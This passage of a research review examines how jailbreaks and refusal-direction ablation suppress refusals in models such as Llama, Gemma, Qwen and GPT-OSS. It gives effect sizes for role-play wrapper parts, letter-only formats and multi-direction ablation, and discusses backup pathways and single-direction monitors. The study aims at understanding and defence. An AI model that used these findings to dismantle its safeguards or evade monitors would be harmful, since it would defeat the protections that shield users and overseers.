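For example, if $r$ = (4, 3) and $\delta$ = (1, 0), the share is 4 / 25 = 0.16. The new difference is a fifth as long as the old one and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, and the share is the product of these two numbers, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A low share can therefore come from a shorter difference, a change of direction, or both.

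The table gives the share that survived in the last quarter of the layers. The two columns for lost refusals cover requests that the model refused normally but not inside the wrapper. The last column covers requests that it refused both with and without the wrapper, of which Qwen3 had none.

| Model and benchmark | At the request, refusal lost | At answer start, refusal lost | At answer start, refusal kept |
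|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B, AdvBench | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B, HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.09 | – |

Most of the contrast between harmful and harmless survives at the request, but very little remains at the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, because information about harm seems to have less influence by the time the model is about to answer. The drop at the start of the answer came from the difference vector both becoming shorter and changing direction.

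This is the best answer so far to the register objection, since the harmful and harmless requests had the same wrapper. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because a long wrapper could weaken the effect of any difference between two requests, whether or not the difference concerns harm. Comparing two harmless requests on different topics would show whether their contrast shrinks too.

Part of the result at the request position is also unsurprising. The wrapper's instructions come after the request, so they can't affect how the model processes its tokens, although the earlier persona and scenario text can.

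A smaller contrast doesn't necessarily mean a lower refusal signal either. If a harmful request has a signal of 6 and its harmless counterpart a signal of 1, the contrast of 5 could shrink to 1 because the harmful signal fell to 2 or because the harmless signal rose to 5. The harmless signal probably didn't rise here. The study reports how often three of the four models refused harmless requests inside the wrappers, and the rate was never above 2.2%.

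The last column fits poorly with a simple version of the single-direction account. On Llama with AdvBench, the share at answer start fell to 0.14 when the model stopped refusing and to 0.30 when it still refused. Most of the drop happened whether or not the attack worked. Lin and colleagues had found much the same on Llama-3 8B.

The gap between the two groups seems real. When Chowdhury and colleagues measured both groups against the same reference, it was between 0.22 and 0.45, and no confidence interval included zero. But some groups were tiny. With one wrapper, Llama refused only 4 of the AdvBench requests and stopped refusing 453.

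The experiment has two other weaknesses. Nobody independently checked the harmless counterparts, and at least two of the AdvBench ones were defective. In the main comparison, the Llama and Qwen models had a generic system message for plain requests but not for role play. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, so the system message probably doesn't explain the result.

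### Persona, scenario and instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues split each wrapper into three parts: a persona, a scenario, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested every combination on Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. Without a wrapper, the models gave harmful answers to 13.9% of the harmful requests. The persona alone raised this to 17.7%, the scenario alone to 19.3%, and the instructions alone to 26.4%.

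Scenario and instructions together raised it by 51.9 points to 65.8%, although their separate effects add up to only 17.9 points. All three parts together raised it to 80.2%.

The scenario and the instructions could succeed only in combination even if both act on the same mechanism, a single refusal signal with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 10, the model refuses above 5, and each part subtracts 3. Either part alone leaves 7, so the model refuses, but both together leave 4, so it answers.

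The percentages make the size of the combined effect look more certain than it is. In the larger version of this experiment, which added Qwen3, the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 labels as uncertain. Under worst-case assumptions about these labels, adding either the scenario or the instructions to the other still increases harmful answers, but the results no longer show that the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects.

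### Does reversing the change restore refusal?

Adding the missing part of the contrast back at the start of the answer, without changing the prompt, brought refusal to 100% with every wrapper on Llama. The best refusal rates ranged from 75.7% to 100% on Gemma and from 71.1% to 100% on Qwen 2.5. On Qwen3, the increase in refusal ranged from 0.2 to 100 percentage points, depending on the wrapper and benchmark.

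These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the changes on the same requests they had used to compute them. They describe this part as exploratory.

They ran a stricter test with settings fixed in advance. For one part of the wrapper at a time, they computed how adding it changed the average activation at answer start, then reversed that change on other requests. The table gives the effects in percentage points, for wrappers with a scenario and instructions but no persona:

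| Model | Scenario reversed, harmful answers | Scenario reversed, refusals | Instructions reversed, harmful answers | Instructions reversed, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | −29.4 | +33.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | −33.1 | +31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | −10.9 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | −35.0 | +37.5 |

The activations at the start of the answer therefore affect whether role play succeeds. In most cases, refusals rose by about as much as harmful answers fell, so the intervention wasn't just producing useless text. But most of these requests had appeared in the researchers' earlier analyses, so they aren't completely new test data.

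Reversing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. Gemma seems to have become more likely to refuse almost anything. Restoring refusal this way therefore doesn't show that the model has regained the ability to refuse requests because they are harmful.

The effects were also less consistent when the wrapper included a persona. On Llama, reversing the scenario then reduced harmful answers by only 14.1 points, and reversing the instructions slightly increased them. The persona may prevent refusal in another way, or it may move the activations so far that the same correction no longer works.

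A more specific test on Llama replaced the outputs of individual parts of the model. The researchers gave three attention heads in one layer the outputs they would have had for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). For the instructions, replacing the output of a single MLP had the largest effect, at 33.3 points. Random groups of heads didn't have these effects.

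Doing the reverse was much less effective. Giving the three heads their role-play outputs without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. The heads seem to account for much of the scenario's effect, but role play must also change something else.

It isn't clear what these heads respond to. The researchers tested whether the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but the results also changed with the wording of the analysis instruction. The researchers don't claim that the heads work by shrinking the contrast at the start of the answer, and no experiment has yet linked the heads to that shrinking.

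### A required answer format can suppress refusal

A prompt can lower the refusal signal without a persona or a disguise. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on open-ended versions of the same questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they usually refused the open-ended one.

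On questions that Llama usually refused, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and about 0.035 in multiple choice. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The evidence comes mainly from Llama, because Qwen's values were all close to zero and it refused few questions.

The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the change. When the prompt listed the answer options without this instruction, Llama's probability of starting with "I", its usual first word in a refusal, was still about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. Telling the model it was answering a multiple-choice question, without restricting the reply, had much less effect. Three different wordings gave similar results.

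The subject of the question hasn't changed here, so disguising the subject can't explain a lower refusal signal. The signal at the start of the answer may partly reflect the kind of answer the model is preparing to write. A refusal sentence is of little use when the model is preparing to output a letter. This is another reason to be careful when comparing the refusal signal across prompts that ask for different kinds of answers, as many role-play prompts do.

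The causal evidence is weak. On Llama, disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters reduced the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65. The probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05, still far below its level without the letter instruction. On Qwen, refusal did not return.

Some of the increase on Llama could come from competition between possible first words, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. Disabling the heads also can't have reversed the drop at layer 11, where the researchers measured the refusal direction, because the heads come later, in roughly the last quarter of the model.

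### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* offers evidence against the idea that each type of attack works through a separate mechanism. A jailbreak vector is the average change in activation that one type of attack causes, and the paper found that a vector from one type can also influence whether another type succeeds. This transfer should be difficult if the mechanisms were separate.

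Subtracting one attack's vector can restore refusal under another attack even if the two attacks work differently. Suppose a persona attack lowers only the refusal signal, by 4, and a code attack lowers both the refusal and harmfulness signals by 4. Subtracting the code attack's vector from a persona prompt raises both signals by 4, which returns refusal to its original level.

Transfer might even work between attacks that change different signals. Adding a harmfulness direction can also cause refusals, so reversing an attack that lowers the harmfulness signal could make a model refuse a persona prompt that had lowered only the refusal signal.

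This also helps explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on unfamiliar attacks. To distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, a probe has to detect what made the attack work, whereas a vector only has to push the model hard enough towards refusal.

The attacks might instead act on different directions at first but all end up suppressing the same one. *HARC* cites *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), among other work, for the view that refusal has several dimensions, including separate directions for role play and hypothetical framing. If these secondary directions feed into a dominant refusal direction, role play could weaken the dominant signal through the role-play direction. The single-direction account would then describe the last step of the attack but not how it began.

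The role-play experiments fit this possibility, though they don't establish it. PAIR fits it less well, unless its refusal signal is lower in the layers that matter. The table brings together what researchers have measured for each class and whether they have changed the activations to test the explanation:

| Attack class | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Still registers as harmful in 91–100% of successes (Zhao and colleagues) | Falls | Restoring the refusal signal makes attacks fail (Yu and colleagues) |
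| Personas and handwritten templates | Often stays high, but registers as harmless in 46.5% of template successes on Qwen2 | Falls | Restoring the refusal signal makes template attacks fail (Yu and colleagues) |
| Persuasion | Registers as harmless in 25–58% of successes | Not clearly established | None on the attack prompts; coupling the signals in training lowers harmfulness ratings |
| Iterative rewriting | Falls below harmless prompts on Llama (*HARC*) | High in *HARC*; lowered in Yu and colleagues | Restoring the refusal signal makes attacks fail (Yu and colleagues); nobody has restored harmfulness alone |
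| Code disguise | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | None on the attack prompts; coupling helps less than for other attacks |
| Role-play wrappers with matched requests | 75–88% of the harmful–harmless contrast survives at the request | 7–25% of the contrast survives at answer start | Reversing the change restores refusal, but also causes refusals of harmless requests (Chowdhury and colleagues) |
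| Letter-only answers | Not measured | Close to harmless prompts on Llama; unclear on Qwen | Disabling answer-letter heads restores a little refusal on Llama and none on Qwen (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*) |

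## If one direction is attacked, do other pathways still produce refusal?

A refusal pathway is a chain of internal computation that contributes to refusal and that an attack can disrupt independently of other pathways. If a model has several, an attack on one direction might leave the rest working. Researchers have mostly tested this by ablation because it lets them know exactly which direction they removed, whereas a prompt attack changes many things at once.

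### A signal can survive without causing refusal

After an attack removes one refusal signal, another can remain in the activations but be too weak to make the model refuse. Finding the second signal therefore doesn't show that the safeguard works.

Suppose an imaginary model has two refusal signals, A and B, each with a strength of 0.6 on a harmful request. The model adds them up and refuses if the total is above a threshold:

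| Threshold | Both signals present (total 1.2) | One signal removed (total 0.6) | Both removed (total 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Removing A leaves B at 0.6 in both rows. With the threshold at 1.0, refusal requires both signals, so the model still represents B but no longer refuses. With the threshold at 0.5, either signal is enough, so the model still refuses when only one is removed.

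If removing any one of several directions stops a refusal, the model is behaving like the first row. The results of Wollschläger and colleagues imply that this happens for some requests. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction had a success rate of about 79%, and ablating the first independent direction had a success rate of about 36%. If both rates cover the same set of requests, each ablation must have worked on its own for at least 15% of them, because the rates add up to 115%. For those requests, neither direction was enough to maintain the refusal once the other was removed.

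A backup could also be dormant. Suppose A normally has a strength of 1.2 and B is at 0, but B rises to 0.6 when A is removed. If the threshold for refusal is 0.5, the model still refuses. The search for independent directions would exclude such a backup, because representational independence requires B to stay the same when A is removed.

### How much of a direction does ablating another one remove?

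Most of the refusal directions that researchers have compared aren't perpendicular, so ablating one also removes part of the others. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, ablating one leaves the other with this length:

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, ablating one leaves $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 87%, of the other's length, even though they overlap substantially. At a cosine of 0.9, 44% is left. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the direction for general harm would leave about 68% of the crime direction's length and 97% of the humanizing direction's.

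These percentages describe the directions, not the signal on a particular request. If one direction is (1, 0) and the other is (0.5, 0.87), their cosine is 0.5. A request with the activation (5, 8.7) lies along the second direction, with a component of about 10. Ablating the first direction leaves (0, 8.7), which reduces the component along the second to about 7.5.

Another request has the activation (10, 0), with a component of 5 along the second direction. Ablating the first direction leaves (0, 0), so the component along the second falls to 0. A moderate cosine between the two directions therefore doesn't show that the second carries a separate signal, though it could.

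### Ablating the directions for different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues ablated their 11 refusal directions one at a time and tested each on prompts from all 11 categories. The table gives the percentage of refusals that ablation removed:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
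| Humanizing requests | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Indeterminate requests | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Unsafe requests (CoCoNot) | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Professional advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Described as a mix of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

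Attacking the general harm direction, which the researchers treat as the core safety direction, removed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. Attacking the direction in the last row removed 69.5% to 87.1%.

Averaging activations over several categories produces a single vector, the mixed direction, and ablating it removes only one component, just as ablating a category's direction does. This is a reason to doubt that each category's direction has ten backups.

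The toy model shows how this can happen. If A and B are the two entries of an activation, the harmful request is at (0.6, 0.6), and the threshold is 0.5. Ablating A's direction leaves (0, 0.6), and the model refuses. Ablating the direction midway between A's and B's, (0.71, 0.71), leaves (0, 0), and the model answers. Two signals can therefore look like backups when researchers remove them separately, even though ablating one well-chosen direction removes both.

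The paper's text seems to contradict the table. It reports that ablating a "safety-derived" direction almost eliminates safety refusals. After this ablation, Gemma refused no requests involving hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% of humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported ones.

The mixed set of test prompts can't explain why the general harm direction did so badly in the table. An appendix gives separate results for safety-related prompts, and there the direction removed only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals. The text must therefore be describing a different direction. The appendix also lists several other single directions:

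| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm, from WildGuardMix | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Another selection of WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Mix of all 11 categories, average of five draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Mix of all 11 categories, best draw | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Filtered mix, average of five draws | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Filtered mix, best draw | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

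The second WildGuardMix direction removed 95.7% of Gemma's safety-related refusals but only 25.0% of its other refusals, so it is probably the safety-derived direction or close to it.

The appendix also shows that the last row of the main table has the wrong description. The Qwen figure matches the second WildGuardMix direction, which isn't a mix of categories. The Llama and Gemma figures match the best draw of the filtered mix. The plain mix of all 11 categories did much worse, removing between 35.0% and 45.8% on average.

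Each WildGuardMix direction comes from 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts in the same benchmark, but one removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and the other removed 75.8%. Mixing categories therefore can't be the reason some directions work so much better. The difference is also hard to reconcile with the same researchers' finding that fresh samples from WildGuardMix give nearly identical directions. The second selection may be an outlier, the two directions may come from different layers or token positions, or one of the results may be wrong.

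Some of the other numbers are doubtful too. For Qwen on XSTest, the main table gives 73.5% but the appendix gives 91.8%. The Llama results cover 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused, but Llama refused only 203 of the prompts in its own test. Some of the refusals counted as removed may therefore be for prompts Llama would have answered anyway. The classifier also only detects refusals, so a useless answer counts as a success for the ablation.

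The low figures for individual categories are therefore weak evidence of backup pathways, because many of those directions may just be bad choices for ablation. Ablating the best single direction removed 96.9% of Gemma's safety-related refusals, so few remained that a backup pathway could explain. It removed 96.8% on Qwen, where the best direction was the XSTest one, and 78.9% on Llama.

Refusals due to missing capability or underspecified requests persist more often. On Gemma, suppressing the same direction removed only 40.6% of them. Joad and colleagues take results like this as a sign that such refusals have additional components, and they may be right.

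Some of the "refusals" that remain after a direction is suppressed may be ordinary, accurate answers. A model that can't hear a recording can't transcribe it, with or without a refusal direction. When the researchers checked their classifier, they found that it counted some requests for clarification and statements of the model's limits as refusals, while human annotators disagreed about these cases.

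### Removing independent directions together

Removing several directions at once is a better test for backups. Wollschläger and colleagues removed their independent directions from Gemma 2 2B, and the attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed. With four removed, it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing further directions raised it less.

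For comparison, ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers together gave no improvement. So removing more directions doesn't automatically make a model more compliant. But this control is weak if the directions are nearly the same, since removing almost the same direction twice has little further effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that the gains show the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal, not several forms of one mechanism. But a single mechanism could produce the same gains. Suppose a request produces four signals of 0.3, and the model refuses when their total is above 0.5. Removing one signal leaves 0.9 and removing two leaves 0.6, so the model still refuses. Removing three leaves 0.3, and it answers. Requests with a lower total would need fewer removals, so the success rate would rise gradually as more signals were removed, even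 though refusal depends on a single threshold.

The gains could also appear because different requests depend on different directions. In that case, after the directions are removed together, the model would answer only requests it had already answered after at least one separate ablation. To find backups, researchers would need to identify requests that the model refuses after every separate ablation but answers after the joint one. The published success rates don't show which requests these are, or whether there are any.

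It would also help to remove the independent directions as well as the difference-in-means direction. Ablating the difference-in-means direction alone failed about 21% of the time on Gemma 2 2B. If the model complied with those requests after the independent directions were also removed, something outside the difference-in-means direction must have been maintaining refusal. The published comparison instead tests the independent directions against the difference-in-means direction.

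Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) also report, in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, that removing several directions suppresses refusal better than removing one. An informal forum report describes the same result in larger Qwen3 models, where removing one direction had not been enough.

Even with these results, removing a single direction could still be enough to suppress refusal. Removing several directions also removes every mixture of them, and removing one of those mixtures alone might have worked. In the toy model with a threshold of 0.5, removing only A or only B fails, but removing both works, and so does removing only the direction midway between them.

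Testing more varied requests would reveal separate pathways. Suppose the model refuses whenever A or B alone is above 0.5. Ablating the direction midway between them still prevents refusal of a request at (0.6, 0.6). But it moves a request at (1.2, 0) to (0.6, −0.6), which the model still refuses because A is above 0.5. Removing both A and B prevents refusal of both requests. A convincing test would therefore compare removing both directions with removing the best single direction, not just the first one researchers tried, on many kinds of request.

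### Do dormant features take over?

The most direct evidence for backup pathways comes from Prakash and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find latents that were inactive at first on a harmful request. Some of these switched on after they suppressed other latents. The researchers call this a hydra effect, a name from earlier research on models that compensate for a missing part.

The success rate fell when the researchers left the silent latents alone. If these latents were acting as backups, the size of the drop suggests that they maintained refusal on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the requests.

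However, the researchers chose all these latents because they point in a similar direction to the usual refusal direction. The silent latents may therefore restore the same refusal signal that the suppressed ones supplied. Ablating the direction itself would also remove the part of the silent latents' output that lies along it. So they could compensate for suppressed latents without being able to compensate for an ablated refusal direction.

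On Llama, 74% of these latents activated on template tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the whole text. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, and nothing comes before that marker, so its activation can't contain information about the request. A latent that activates there is responding to the researchers' changes to the model, not to harm in the request. It could still push the model towards refusal, but it would do so for harmless requests too.

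On Gemma, the latents fired on a wider range of tokens, though the opening marker was still the most common, at 16%. Forcing them on at that marker, at a low setting, made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful. At a higher setting, Gemma refused to discuss meditation's benefits, so these latents can cause refusals, at least on Gemma. The same test on Llama produced mostly garbled text with an occasional "no".

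One step in the analysis is also hard to understand. Prakash and colleagues kept only the requests for which suppressing the silent latents on their own affected the outcome. But suppressing a latent that is off at every token changes nothing, so if the description is accurate, some of the "silent" latents must have been active at some token.

In another of their experiments, the latents seem to act in sequence rather than as backups for each other. The researchers used a model of how latents interact to find a second set related to the first. Suppressing only the second set jailbroke Llama on 330 of 372 requests. It also switched off 12% of the active latents in the first set and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%.

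The second set apparently feeds the first, so refusal fails when either is missing. On Gemma, suppressing the second set alone jailbroke only 8 requests. Suppressing the first set switched the second off completely, whereas a dormant backup would have switched on.

Suppressing the latents may also have damaged Llama more generally. Its average prediction loss on The Pile, a large collection of text, rose from 2.46 to 3.35, while ablating the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Suppressing the same number of random active latents caused no jailbreaks on Llama, so general damage probably doesn't fully explain the jailbreaks.

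### Many parts can feed one signal

A model can have many redundant components that contribute to refusal and still depend on one direction. Suppose ten attention heads each add 0.12 along that direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 1.0. Removing any one head leaves 1.08, so the model still refuses. Ablating the direction removes all ten contributions at once, so the model answers.

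*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a result on Qwen2.5 1.5B that would fit with other pathways still producing refusal. Disabling any one of the model's 336 attention heads had no effect on refusal, and neither did disabling a whole attention layer in the middle of the model. Disabling the first attention layer made the model produce gibberish, which the phrase-matching score counted as non-refusals, so refusal appeared to be eliminated.

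Yin and colleagues made Llama-3 8B comply by altering only eight attention heads, but they pushed those heads against refusal instead of switching them off. Pushing them could also overcome other heads' contributions to refusal.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) gives more direct evidence against backup pathways for a particular direction. On 64 harmful prompts, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 60 (93.8%) to 4 (6.3%), so backup pathways could have maintained refusal on at most those 4.

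The researchers also disabled the 3,000 internal connections, out of about 261,000, that ranked highest for their effect on the refusal signal at layer 15, which lowered the refusal rate to 20.3%. Restoring only the signal's normal value at that layer for every prompt token then recovered 94.2% of the lost log-odds of refusal, a graded measure of how strongly the model leans towards refusing.

So after those connections were removed, restoring one number per token was almost enough to bring back the tendency to refuse. The experiment's design made this result more likely, because the researchers had selected the connections for their effect on that same number. They don't claim that refusal in general has only one dimension.

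### When ablation fails, and what counts as refusal

Single-direction ablation failed most clearly on GPT-OSS 20B. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt produced a coherent non-refusal for only 4% of the requests the model had refused. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the model's reasoning had no effect. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The researchers conclude that refusal in this model is distributed.

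*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating one direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, including GPT-OSS 20B. It also found refusal harder to separate from general capabilities in these models than in ordinary chat models. The two studies used different directions, requests and scoring methods, so their results may be compatible. Given how much the choice of prompts mattered for Joad and colleagues, the failure of attacks on three directions doesn't prove that GPT-OSS has other pathways that produce refusal.

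Ablation can also change how a model declines without making it comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) distinguishes formal refusals, such as "I cannot", from deflections, where the model changes the subject or reframes the request.

On Gemma 2 9B, removing one set of refusal components at layer 31 reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of responses were deflections, and the other 10% were neither. In another category, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. The percentages are all multiples of five, so the samples may have been as small as 20.

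A phrase-matching score would probably count many of these deflections as lost refusals, even though the user doesn't get a harmful answer. Researchers need to check for harmful answers, deflections and gibberish separately to find out whether another pathway still protects the model.

### Monitors and training that rely on one direction

A monitor can use a signal even when it no longer produces refusal. In the toy model with a threshold of 1.0, an attack that removes A makes the model comply, but B is still at 0.6. A monitor that reads only A misses the attack, but one that also reads B could detect it.

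The second direction should overlap as little as possible with the first, because an attack on one direction also weakens the signal along similar ones. Several safety directions from Joad and colleagues have cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another, so monitoring all of them might add little protection.

The harmfulness direction at the request position is a better candidate, because Zhao and colleagues found it nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in Llama-2. It would still miss some persuasion and rewriting attacks, which lower the harmfulness signal too.

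Training against attacks on one direction has a similar weakness. When Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse with the refusal direction removed, ablation became much less effective. In the toy model, such training could strengthen B until it produces refusal by itself, which would give the model a backup. But it could also move the whole signal from A to B, and the model would then resist any attack on A but fail if an attack removed B.

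Testing the trained model only with the old direction can't distinguish these outcomes. Developers would need to compute new directions after training, test them separately and together, and try more than one way of choosing the prompts. For example, ablating Joad and colleagues' general harm direction barely reduced Gemma's refusals, but ablating another direction from the same benchmark removed three-quarters of them.
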